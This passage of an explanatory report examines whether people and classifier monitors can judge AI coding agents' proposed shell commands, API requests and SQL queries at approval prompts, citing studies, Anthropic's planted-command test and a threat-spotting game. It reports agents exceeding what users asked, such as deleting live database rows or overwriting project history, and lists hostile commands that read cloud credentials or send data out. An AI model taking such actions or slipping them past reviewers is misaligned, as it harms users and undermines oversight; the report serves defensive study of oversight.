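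Even the names of ordinary commands are a poor guide to what they do. `sort` and `uniq` sound as if they only display text, but both can write to a file without any `>` in the line. shmulc cites a study of 1,709 denylists, which are lists of command names to block. Depending on the operation, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it omitted at least one command that could perform it. To block all file reading on the study's reference machine, a list would have needed an average of 217 more names. The people who wrote those lists were presumably trying to think of every dangerous command, which a reviewer at a prompt does not do.

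### What shell programmers say they find difficult

There is little direct research on how people cope with this. Horowitz and Heer looked for formal studies of the difficulties people have with shell scripts and found none. For their own small study, they used social media to recruit seven men aged 28 to 42 with 1 to 20 years of shell experience. They interviewed the men before and after four tasks using ShellVis, which runs a script on a protected copy of the files and shows what each line changed.

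In the first interview, most of the seven participants quickly listed problems, and one answered that "everything" was difficult. The most common complaint was that they used the shell too rarely to remember its notation and had to keep looking up the same things. One compared commands to "magic spells". Several had been through disasters, and one described himself as "extremely paranoid" after seeing files disappear. Three said they put `echo` in front of a dangerous command so that the shell prints the filled-in line instead of running it. In effect, they don't trust themselves to predict how the shell will rewrite the command. Another participant asked for ShellVis to display the command with its variables filled in.

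One task resembled an approval prompt. The participants received a script, supposedly written by a code assistant, that was meant to delete the folders of users who had closed their accounts. They had to say whether it was correct:

```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

A script reads a file of departing users' names one line at a time and deletes the folder for each name. For a line containing `maria`, it deletes `users/maria`. But if the file also contains a blank line, the name is empty, the path becomes `users/`, and the script deletes every user's folder. A programmer might suspect this problem from reading the script, but would have to check the file to know whether it contains a blank line.

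Horowitz and Heer report that participants found the blank line, but all of them were using ShellVis, so the study can't show how many would have caught the mistake from the text alone. The question "Is it correct?" also makes people suspicious in a way that a routine approval prompt does not.

Seven people are enough to show that some experienced users have a difficulty, but not how common it is. If one in five shell programmers had a certain problem, about 21% of random groups of seven would include nobody who had it. This group also wasn't random. Horowitz and Heer warn that recruiting through social networks probably attracted people sympathetic to the project, that they designed the tasks to suit the tool, and that the results don't show how useful it is to beginners.

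The complaints about memory also concern writing commands, which an agent now does for the user. Reading a command is probably easier than writing one, so these complaints may overstate how hard it is to review one. But someone who writes a command has at least thought about its parts. Gyawali and colleagues argue that AI-written commands distance users from the logic of what runs, which makes mistakes harder to predict and notice.

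### Which commands can a reader judge?

Even software can't always work out from a shell command's text what it will do. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, wanted to speed up scripts by analysing them in advance, but found that variables and inner commands often make this impossible without knowing the current state of the shell and the files. Their system therefore analyses scripts as they run. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, observe that even very careful shell programmers discover devastating bugs only when the program runs.

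Software can still look for commands that *could* go wrong. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a program that searches scripts for ways they might delete a system folder. For each command, Shseer needs a specification of what must be true of the files beforehand and what will be true afterwards. A skilled reviewer can do something similar by considering the worst value a variable could have, or the worst set of files a pattern could match. How well this works for the reviewer depends on the command.

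| Proposed action | What a skilled reader can tell from the text | What only the machine can show |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir /home/ana/reports` | It creates one empty folder or fails | Whether a folder of that name already exists |
| `rm /logs/*.log` | It deletes files directly in `/logs` whose names match the pattern | Which files match, and where `/logs` leads if it is a link |
| `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` | It empties some folder, at worst the whole disk | The value of `WORKDIR` |
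| `npm run analyze` | It runs a command from the project | The entry in `package.json` and every file it leads to |

These readings assume that the command names have their usual meanings on the machine. If they do, a reader can safely approve the `mkdir` command, and can approve `rm /logs/*.log` if every file it might delete is expendable. Some mistakes are also fully visible in the text, as in GNU's example of `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space turns one harmless target into two, the first of which is the root folder. Training would help people notice that space.

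Even a trained user can't predict from the text alone what `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` or `npm run analyze` will do, because the first depends on the value of a variable and the second on a script defined in `package.json`. An expert's only advantage is knowing to print the variable or open the file. That check has to be done in the same shell and on the same files that the command will use, and it is no longer valid if the agent changes either before the command runs.

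## What can an API request or database query do that its text does not show?

A reviewer who doubts a shell command can print a variable it uses or open a script it runs, because both are usually on the user's own machine. An API request goes to a program on someone else's computer, and the reviewer normally can't read its code. The request contains a method such as `DELETE`, an address, and some parameters, which are named values like a date or a calendar's identifier. The service's code and settings determine everything else about what the request does.

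### Deleting a calendar entry

Google's *Events*, the reference page for deleting an entry from Google Calendar, gives this request:

`DELETE https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/calendars/calendarId/events/eventId`

A real request has identifiers in place of `calendarId` and `eventId`, but it doesn't include the meeting's title or guests, so a reviewer has to look up the event just to learn which meeting would be cancelled. The optional `sendUpdates` parameter controls who is notified. The value `all` notifies every guest, `externalOnly` notifies only guests who don't use Google Calendar, and `none` notifies nobody. An older parameter, `sendNotifications`, is `false` by default, but Google warns that "some emails might still be sent" even then.

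When an agent omits an optional parameter, the software that fills in a default may not be Google's. eSeGeCe's *TsgcHTTP_Google_Cloud_Calendar_API_Client.Event_Delete Method* documents a library that builds requests to Google for programmers. Its delete function sets `aSendUpdates` to `'all'` unless the programmer specifies another value. Nylas, which offers one interface to several companies' calendars, uses a parameter called `notify_participants`. According to Qodex's *Delete an Event*, a copy of Nylas's documentation, the parameter defaults to `true`, and Microsoft accounts do not support `false`. A reviewer who sees `notify_participants=false` on an approval prompt therefore can't assume that no one will be notified if the calendar is Microsoft's.

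Neither notifying guests by default nor leaving them unnotified is right for every deletion. Guests who aren't notified may turn up for a cancelled meeting, while someone tidying last month's calendar may send cancellations for meetings that have already happened. OpenWork Labs' *Delete/cancel a Google Calendar event after explicit confirmation* describes an API whose sample reply includes `"sendUpdates": "none"`. This is a useful record of the notification setting, but the reply arrives after the person has confirmed the deletion.

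Omitted parameters also cause bugs for the programmers who build agents. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,268 posts and code samples about bugs in agents. A missing optional parameter was the root cause of 8.0% of the bugs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 4.7% of those from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most of the Stack Overflow bugs (60.6%) made the program crash. People notice crashes, so the study probably undercounts mistakes that don't cause one, such as sending an unwanted email.

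A request can also include a parameter whose meaning is unclear. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a test of how agents cope with realistic services, includes a function that sets a device's temperature, but the function's description omits the unit. `temperature_set(temperature="25")` could therefore make a room warm (25°C) or freezing (25°F). The test also has functions with confusingly similar names, such as `get_user_inventory`, which lists the devices a user owns, and `get_device_inventory`, which returns a warehouse's stock.

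### Charges, webhooks and access rights

Suppose an agent working for an online shop proposes this request:

`POST /orders/1842 {"status": "shipped"}`

The text describes a change to one word in one record, but the shop may have set its payment system to charge the customer's card when an order is marked as shipped. It may also use webhooks, which are messages that a service automatically sends to other programs when something happens. One webhook could book a courier, and another could make the accounting program issue an invoice. If the parcel is still on the shelf, the shop may have charged the customer and booked the courier by mistake.

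The API's documentation wouldn't reveal any of this, because it describes what the service does for all its customers, and the shop's owner set up the webhooks on a settings page, perhaps years ago. The reviewer would have to know that the page exists, and might also have to find out what each receiving program does with the message.

A request can also change access rights indirectly. On many storage services, moving a file into a shared folder makes it readable to everyone who can open the folder, but the request doesn't list those people. Adding a colleague to a group called `finance` may give that person access to the payroll, and a reviewer can't tell without looking up what the group can open. Some harms result only from several permitted requests in a row, so checking each request's effects separately won't reveal them.

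### What "safe" means in the HTTP standard

Many APIs use HTTP, the rules browsers and websites use to communicate. Its current standard, RFC 9110, defines two properties that seem useful to a reviewer. A method is *safe* if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the sender neither requests nor expects a change on the server. It is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once.

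| Method | Usual purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET` | Fetch something | Yes | Yes |
| `PUT` | Create or replace something at a given address | No | Yes |
| `DELETE` | Remove something | No | Yes |
| `POST` | Whatever the service defines, such as placing an order | No | No |

These properties mainly help software. A search engine can follow links with `GET`, which should not damage anything. If the connection drops during a `DELETE`, a program can send the request again, because the entry should be gone either way, whereas repeating a `POST` might place a second order. An idempotent request can still do harm, such as erasing a family's photographs.

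The standard also recommends that software distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones when it offers actions to a user, so that the user knows when a request might change something. Seeing `GET` therefore gives a reviewer some reassurance. But the definition of a safe method covers only what the sender asks for, and the standard explicitly permits a service to do more. Its own example is a click on an advertisement, which sends a safe request and often charges the advertiser's account. According to the standard, the sender isn't accountable for the charge because they didn't request it.

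Repeating an idempotent request can also have effects that accumulate. The service may log every repetition or save a new revision each time. If a request to delete a calendar entry is sent twice, the service could delete the entry once but email the guests both times.

An older version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, states that nobody can ensure that a `GET` request has no side effects, and that some services have them by design. The current version requires owners of websites that put the action in the address, as in `page?do=delete`, to disable that action for safe methods such as `GET`, because otherwise a program that merely follows every link will trigger it. If an owner ignores this rule, a `GET` request can still delete the page.

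So "safe" is a promise by whoever runs the service. That promise is probably reliable at a large company, whose customers would quickly notice if a `GET` request deleted data. It is less reliable when an independent developer wrote the connector last week. An approval prompt that shows only a tool's name may also not reveal the HTTP method.

The method can also make a harmless request look risky. Some services use `POST` for long searches, and a reviewer who refuses every `POST` would block those too. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, define a new method for this purpose. `QUERY` carries content for the server to process, as `POST` does, but it is safe and idempotent. Even so, the server may create something new while answering it, as an earlier draft, IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), points out. (The IETF is the body that publishes internet standards.)

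### Deleting one customer

In a database, many of the hidden effects come from the schema, which defines the tables and the links between them. An invented shop has three tables:

```
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  id          INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id INTEGER REFERENCES customers(id) ON DELETE CASCADE
);
CREATE TABLE order_lines (
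  id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id INTEGER REFERENCES orders(id) ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

Each order belongs to a customer, and each order line, such as "two blue mugs", belongs to an order. `ON DELETE CASCADE` tells the database that when a row disappears, the rows that depend on it should disappear too. An agent now proposes:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4217;`

Suppose a command deletes customer 4217, who has 12 orders with 3 lines each. The command mentions only the customer, but the deletion cascades to the orders and their 36 lines, removing 49 rows in total. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, reports `DELETE 1` because it doesn't count the rows that a cascade removes, so somebody who checked the log afterwards would find nothing odd.

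With a different rule linking orders to customers, the same command does something else:

| Rule in the `orders` table | What the command does |
|---|---|
| `ON DELETE CASCADE` | Deletes 49 rows |
| `ON DELETE SET NULL` | Deletes 1 row and blanks the customer number in 12 orders |
| No `ON DELETE` rule | Fails with an error and deletes nothing |

The cascade may be what the user wants. If the customer has asked the shop to erase all data about them, deleting 49 rows is correct. If the user only wanted to remove a duplicate entry, the shop has lost 12 sales from its accounts. A reviewer needs the schema to know that a cascade will happen, and the data to know how many rows it will delete.

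### Triggers, conditions and reads that write

A schema can also contain triggers, small programs that the database runs when certain rows change. Suppose the shop has a trigger that adds goods back to the stock count when somebody deletes an order line. This works well for orders that customers cancel before delivery. But when deleting customer 4217 also deletes 36 old order lines, the trigger adds back goods that left the warehouse long ago, and the shop can then sell mugs it doesn't have. Whether the trigger runs in this case depends on the database program. PostgreSQL runs triggers for rows that a cascade deletes, while MySQL traditionally does not.

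A missing condition is easier to spot. `UPDATE customers SET newsletter = FALSE WHERE id = 4217;` unsubscribes one customer. Without the `WHERE` condition, it unsubscribes everybody. A reader who knows that an `UPDATE` without a condition applies to the whole table can see the mistake from the text alone, but somebody who doesn't know SQL, the language of these commands, may well find the shorter version less alarming.

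A condition can also be present and do nothing. Consider this command:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts);`

The command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts)` appears to delete the orders of customers who have closed their accounts. But suppose the `closed_accounts` table has no `customer_id` column because its creator named the column `account_id`. The database then uses `customer_id` from `orders` instead of reporting an error, so it compares each order's customer number with itself. As long as `closed_accounts` contains at least one row, the command deletes every order that has a customer number. An expert could read the command several times without noticing the mistake, because only the schema shows that the column is missing.

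A `SELECT` command, which reads data, can also change it by calling a function that writes. `SELECT monthly_summary('2026-11');` might only add up November's sales, or it might also overwrite last week's corrected version with the result. PostgreSQL's `nextval` function is a milder case: `SELECT nextval('invoice_number');` takes the next number from a counter, and that number stays used even if the user cancels the rest of the work. An approval rule that lets through everything beginning with `SELECT` would allow both. A read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses changes to ordinary tables, is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the query correctly.

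### How people check SQL that a system wrote

Researchers have mostly studied whether people can correct SQL that a system wrote from a plain-language question, which is a simpler task than predicting cascades and triggers.

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave nine novices, ten intermediate users and seven experienced users 45 minutes each to repair as many database queries as they could. The software picked the queries at random from real mistakes by three systems that translate plain-language questions into queries, and it offered either no help or one of three aids. The first aid split a query into steps, explained each in plain language and showed intermediate results. The second drew the query as a diagram of tables and links. The third was a chatbot that asked about doubtful parts and rewrote the query.

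The aids made no significant difference. People repaired 55% of queries without help, 56% with the step-by-step explanation, 60% with the diagram and 53% with the chatbot. Difficulty mattered much more. Across all conditions, people repaired 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones.

Experience affected which aids people used when the software offered them:

| Aid | Novice | Intermediate | Experienced |
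|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 86% | 84% | 53% |
| Diagram | 88% | 90% | 43% |
| Chatbot | 38% | 44% | 41% |

Experienced users often read the SQL directly. One called the step-by-step view redundant because most errors "can be found at first glance". But they liked seeing example tables and which word in the question corresponded to which column. Less experienced users valued the explanations and the diagram, which helped them understand the query. Another participant noticed a problem when an intermediate step returned no rows. Everyone disliked the chatbot, partly because it introduced new errors. When one person asked it to change a column in one part of a query, it also changed a different part.

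These figures record which aids people used, but not who found the error. They also weaken the finding that the aids didn't help, because Ning and colleagues counted a task as unaided when the participant ignored the aid. Experienced users ignored the explanations and diagrams most often, so more of their work was counted as unaided. This may have raised the unaided score and hidden a benefit for novices.

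A newer tool, SQLucid, did better in its makers' own test. It combines plain-language explanations with highlighting and lets users edit the query directly. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), the 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, against 67% with the step-by-step aid that Ning and colleagues tested and 56% with the chatbot. The gap between novices and experts also narrowed. Ning and colleagues suspect that earlier tests of such aids used easier queries than theirs, which might explain part of the difference.

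We can't infer much about approval prompts from either result, because repairing a query is different from noticing that it needs repair. Ning and colleagues showed participants only incorrect queries, so we can't use their data to calculate how often users would block correct ones.

### Whether people notice a quietly wrong query

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested a task closer to ordinary work. They hired 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions to answer from three databases. Ten wrote the SQL themselves. The other ten used a commercial system, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that wrote queries they could read, edit and run before submitting an answer.

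People who used the AI system took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Part of it came from one session in which the system kept timing out. Without that session, the figures are 50% and 64%.

For approval, the more important finding is that 34 of the AI group's 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query with the condition `LIKE '%Adam%'`, which matches any name containing those letters, including Douglas Adams. The query returned 39 authors instead of 21. In a `DELETE` command, the same condition would remove 18 authors too many, and a cascade might delete their books as well.

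The participants could read SQL and saw the result of a query before they submitted it, whereas a reviewer at an approval prompt has to decide before the query runs. But the participants received a fixed $100 whether or not their answers were right, so they had less reason to check than someone responsible for the database.

Recordings of 11 participants give some idea of how they checked. Those who wrote their own SQL explored the tables first. Two of the four recorded users of the AI system checked column names mainly after it had produced a query. One of the four said that "the query given by the AI is correct" and then added that they would verify it quickly. Participants looked at the schema on nearly every task, so doing so didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Satisfaction didn't either, as users of the AI system made a positive remark on 23 tasks and got 10 of them wrong.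 Confusion was more informative, since they solved 31% of the tasks on which they voiced it and 67% of the others, though with four people this is weak evidence.

The researchers didn't record the system's first version of each query, so these data don't show how often people noticed and fixed a wrong query on screen. Ipeirotis and Zheng's top question for future work is therefore whether users notice when the model writes a wrong query that runs normally. They propose planting such queries and measuring how often people catch them, with the SQL visible to some and hidden from others. They also want to test people who can't read SQL.

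The question still seems open. The paper's revised version continues to list it as future work, and no later study appears to have run the experiment on SQL. The nearest evidence is the test by Kaufman and colleagues, in which programmers did poorly at spotting incorrect assertions about short Python functions. Those programmers could see the whole function, but a person checking SQL may also need to know the schema and what the tables contain.

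## How often do people catch a dangerous command?

Anthropic has tested whether people catch dangerous commands, though no similar test exists yet for SQL. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and had them work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

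The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also tried the same commands on the classifier behind auto mode, the setting in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

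| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

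### How far to trust the 13.6%

These figures come from Anthropic's announcement that it was making auto mode the default, so the company had a reason to welcome a low human score. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how clear the danger was. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that auto mode is better than constant questions, but that 11% of the harmful actions would still get through.

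The missing over-blocking rate is a bigger problem. If the testers also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. If they refused 3%, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing.

There is at least some evidence that the classifier didn't reach 89% by blocking everything in sight. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. The same evaluation included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission.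 "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes to a project's code.)

Anthropic collected those 52 actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused what the agent proposed. So people catch some overreach in real work, but nobody has published what share.

Many programmers with something to lose report habits similar to those of the testers, who may have been careless because the stakes were low. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey included 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical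 or operational harm if they failed. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Another model graded each session for harm. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions at least involved people's own work, but users could choose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier things.

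### The fall during a session

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Most laboratory studies are too short to show such a decline. Hossain and colleagues, for example, asked each of their 80 reviewers to make only 12 decisions.

Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap.

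Even so, the fall looks like a loss of attention, since a person who knows what `rm -rf` does will still know it two hours later. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that while using a coding agent, you don't care what commands it gives as long as it reaches the goal.

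The early rate is harder to explain. Suppose that people who don't read a prompt always approve it. The catch rate is then the share of testers who read the prompt, multiplied by the share of those readers who recognise the danger and refuse. Very different combinations give 17%:

| | Read the prompt early on | Readers who refuse | Early catch rate | Must read the prompt later for a 5% catch rate |
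|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive but confused | 85% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| Knowledgeable but inattentive | 20% | 85% | 17% | 6% |

The share who read the prompt falls by about 70% in both rows, so we can't use the decline to tell which row is closer to the truth. Some testers may also have read and understood the command but approved it because nothing they did in a test environment seemed to matter.

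### A one-minute game

Players of a browser game did far better. In the game, described in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the player supervises an imaginary coding agent and has one minute to approve or deny its commands. A mistake freezes the game for a couple of seconds. scalex.dev later published results from about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, which is roughly ten decisions a run, or six seconds each. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical run contained three or four.

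On average, players caught 66.3% of the threats. They approved everything in 7% of cases, and 32.9% of runs ended with a negative score, which means that the penalties for mistakes outweighed the points for correct answers. How often players missed a threat depended heavily on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, an attempt to delete everything on the machine | 11.7% |
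| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden job to the computer's schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

The threat that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time.

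Players also refused many commands that the game counted as harmless. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although programmers routinely run it to delete generated files before rebuilding a project. They blocked `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, which stops whatever is using network port 3000, usually a test server that has crashed, 43% of the time. The highest rate among these examples was 59%, for a command that makes `npm` download packages from a company's internal server.

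The players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Wirbelwind, who made the game, presented it there in *Continue?*, and some replies describe playing for fun or looking for loopholes. One person tried denying everything and then approving everything. Denying everything earned the title "security-conscious engineer" until Wirbelwind changed the scoring. Another player reached the top 18% by refusing whatever didn't look safe at a glance. The statistics count runs, so a person who played several times and learned the answers counts more than once.

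### Why players did better than testers

Anthropic called its planted commands clearly dangerous, so they are most comparable to the obviously destructive commands in the game. Players caught 88.3% of those, while the testers caught 13.6% of Anthropic's planted commands.

Players knew the game was about spotting threats. About one in three commands was a threat, and they saw a pop-up when they had let one through. Anthropic's testers had no such warning. They were working on a coding task, and the single planted command appeared among otherwise routine prompts.

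The game also encouraged people to refuse, because a needless refusal only lost them some points and a little time and didn't leave a real project unfinished. People supervising an agent outside a game sometimes refuse readily too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions.

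Differences in knowledge may also explain some of the gap. Anthropic calls its participants "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Neither description indicates how well they knew the shell. The game's players may have known it better, or at least cared more about security.

If testers who read the planted command would have recognised it as often as players recognised obvious destruction (88.3%), then only about 19% of testers read it early in a session, and about 6% after 50 prompts. The true shares are probably higher, because the players' 88.3% includes people who denied everything, and some testers may have known less than the players. Still, most testers probably barely looked at the command. Lack of knowledge could explain the whole gap only if people doing a paid coding study were several times worse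 than the players at recognising blatant destruction.

Players in the game also missed slightly more threats towards the end of the run, after improving once they were past the first few commands. This held even when players who blocked everything were left out. One minute is a short time for fatigue to set in, and scalex.dev suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

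### Alarming words and familiar names

Players refused the harmless `rm -rf dist/` more often (45%) than the harmful `npm run analyze` (35.3%). `rm -rf` is a notorious command, while `npm run analyze` sounds like a request for a report.

In the game, the agent's log showed the script behind `npm run analyze` just above the approval prompt. The script ran an ordinary tool for measuring the size of a website, then sent the output to an outside server. Two other commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, worked the same way. Players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

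The players who approved `npm run analyze` had the necessary information in front of them, so they either didn't read it or didn't understand it. Six seconds is very little time to find a line in a log and work out where it sends data, and many might have noticed if they'd had a minute. They also couldn't refuse everything that began with `npm run`, because the game counted `npm run build` as safe, so they had to check more than the name to get both right.

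People refused obviously destructive commands about twice as often as `rm -rf dist/`, so many of them must have looked at what the command would delete, not just at its wording. Their judgement got worse when the harm depended on a later step. For example, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` only displays a file. To see the danger, a reviewer has to realise that the agent will then have the keys to a cloud account and might send them somewhere else.

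Some of the answers scored as mistakes reflected disagreement about what counts as a threat. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the shell's settings, 45.9% of the time. The game classed this as a threat because some people keep passwords and keys in that file, but several programmers on Hacker News said they never would. Another saw no harm in letting an agent list the file names in a documents folder. So the 35.0% miss rate for reading files outside the project probably overstates how many people failed to understand what would happen.

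The same goes for some of the refusals, which came from players who understood the commands well but lacked the facts to rule out harm. One player declined commands like `rm -rf` when they gave only a relative path, because the game didn't show which folder the agent was working in. Another pointed out that the `kill` command could also close a browser that had the test page open. A third objected that an unfamiliar download server might belong to an attacker. Wirbelwind agreed that this command deserved suspicion and promised to reclassify it as a threat, but the later statistics still list it as harmless.

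One player made the opposite mistake. They knew a command would delete everything in their `Projects` folder, but approved it because they thought the agent had described it correctly. Afterwards they concluded they must have misread the description while rushing.

The game suggests that people recognise alarming words better than they predict effects. The evidence is strongest for familiar commands that run something hidden, and weaker for commands that read private files, where people disagree about the harm. Real incidents involve both inattention and uninformative prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. One such prompt showed only `python3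 setup.py`, another command that runs something hidden.

Software that judges commands by their text has the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks that had the same request and command and differed only in the tool the command would run. In one example, the user asks an agent to clear out old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make` in both tasks. Approvers that relied on text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts.

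## Do experts judge proposed actions better than other users?

People who know the shell should judge commands at an approval prompt better than people who don't, because they can predict effects that others would miss. For example, they know that `sort` can overwrite a file and that an empty variable can make a clean-up command delete the wrong files. But expertise could also make people check less. A programmer who has approved `npm test` many times may recognise it and approve it without reading it, and someone who is confident of spotting trouble may not look for it. Both effects could occur, and which is stronger may depend on the action.

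"Expert" is also ambiguous here, because a reviewer may know a lot about commands, about a particular agent, or about the subject of the task. For example, a photographer who doesn't know the `rm` command may still know better than a programmer which folder holds the wedding pictures.

### What experts understand about programs

*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews comparisons of expert and novice programmers made long before AI agents existed. It reports that novices typically rely on superficial cues and see a complex system mainly as a structure, while experts understand what its parts do. In a debugging study by Gugerty and Olson, skilled programmers worked faster than novices, found the bug more often and hardly ever introduced new ones. These findings support the idea that experts know more about the effects of actions. But the review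 also argues that the gap matters mainly in extended work on large, difficult problems, so it would matter less when a user spends a few seconds judging one command.

*Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* reports an experiment with results less favourable to experts. Experts and novices studied a database program for 35 minutes and then answered questions about it. Experts scored higher on static information, such as what the program consists of (5.00 against 4.36), but no better than novices on dynamic information, which concerns what happens when the program runs. Users need dynamic information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. This is only one experiment on one kind of program, but it shows that people can know a program's parts better without being better at predicting its behaviour.

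### What practitioners look at instead

About 70% of the 115 software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had worked in IT for at least six years. Of all respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, and 24.3% said they partly did. Yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to do, so at least 41 people had this doubt despite saying they fully understood their agents' behavior.

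The two answers can both be true, because a person can know how an agent normally works and still distrust its account of a particular step. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". The interviewees were also less sure of themselves than the survey respondents, and almost half of the 18 described their understanding as partial or absent. One understood only the output and "observable things". Another knew some machine learning principles but not what their code editor was doing internally.

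Fewer than half of respondents say they read permission requests carefully. Of all respondents, 31.8% check only which file the request names, and 25.2% focus only on the command or the title. Many judge a request by cues that are quicker to check than its full effects. These cues often work, but the commands discussed earlier show how each can mislead.

| Cue | What respondents reported | A misleading case |
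|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | 98.1% are more willing to allow read-only access | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` only reads a file, but it exposes the keys to a cloud account |
| Scope | 81.3% are more willing when access is clearly bounded | `rm -rf` on one folder can still delete 15,000 photos |
| Fit with the task | 63.6% check unexpected requests more carefully | `npm run analyze` sounds like part of the job |
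| Familiarity | 33.6% have become less careful over time | `npm test` runs whatever the project's files now contain |

Using these cues well takes some expertise. For example, users have to know that `-exec` makes `find` run another program to recognize that a search might do more than read files. Experts may therefore use the cues more accurately than beginners, even when they don't work out an action's full effect.

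Some practitioners also have fixed limits, with 56.1% saying they would never grant an agent administrator access and 61.7% saying they would never let it see sensitive data. Following these rules takes little prediction, so a non-technical user could do it too if the prompt made clear when a rule applied.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners in a survey how they decide, but didn't ask about their seniority, so the answers can't show whether senior practitioners decide better than junior ones.

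### Experience with an agent

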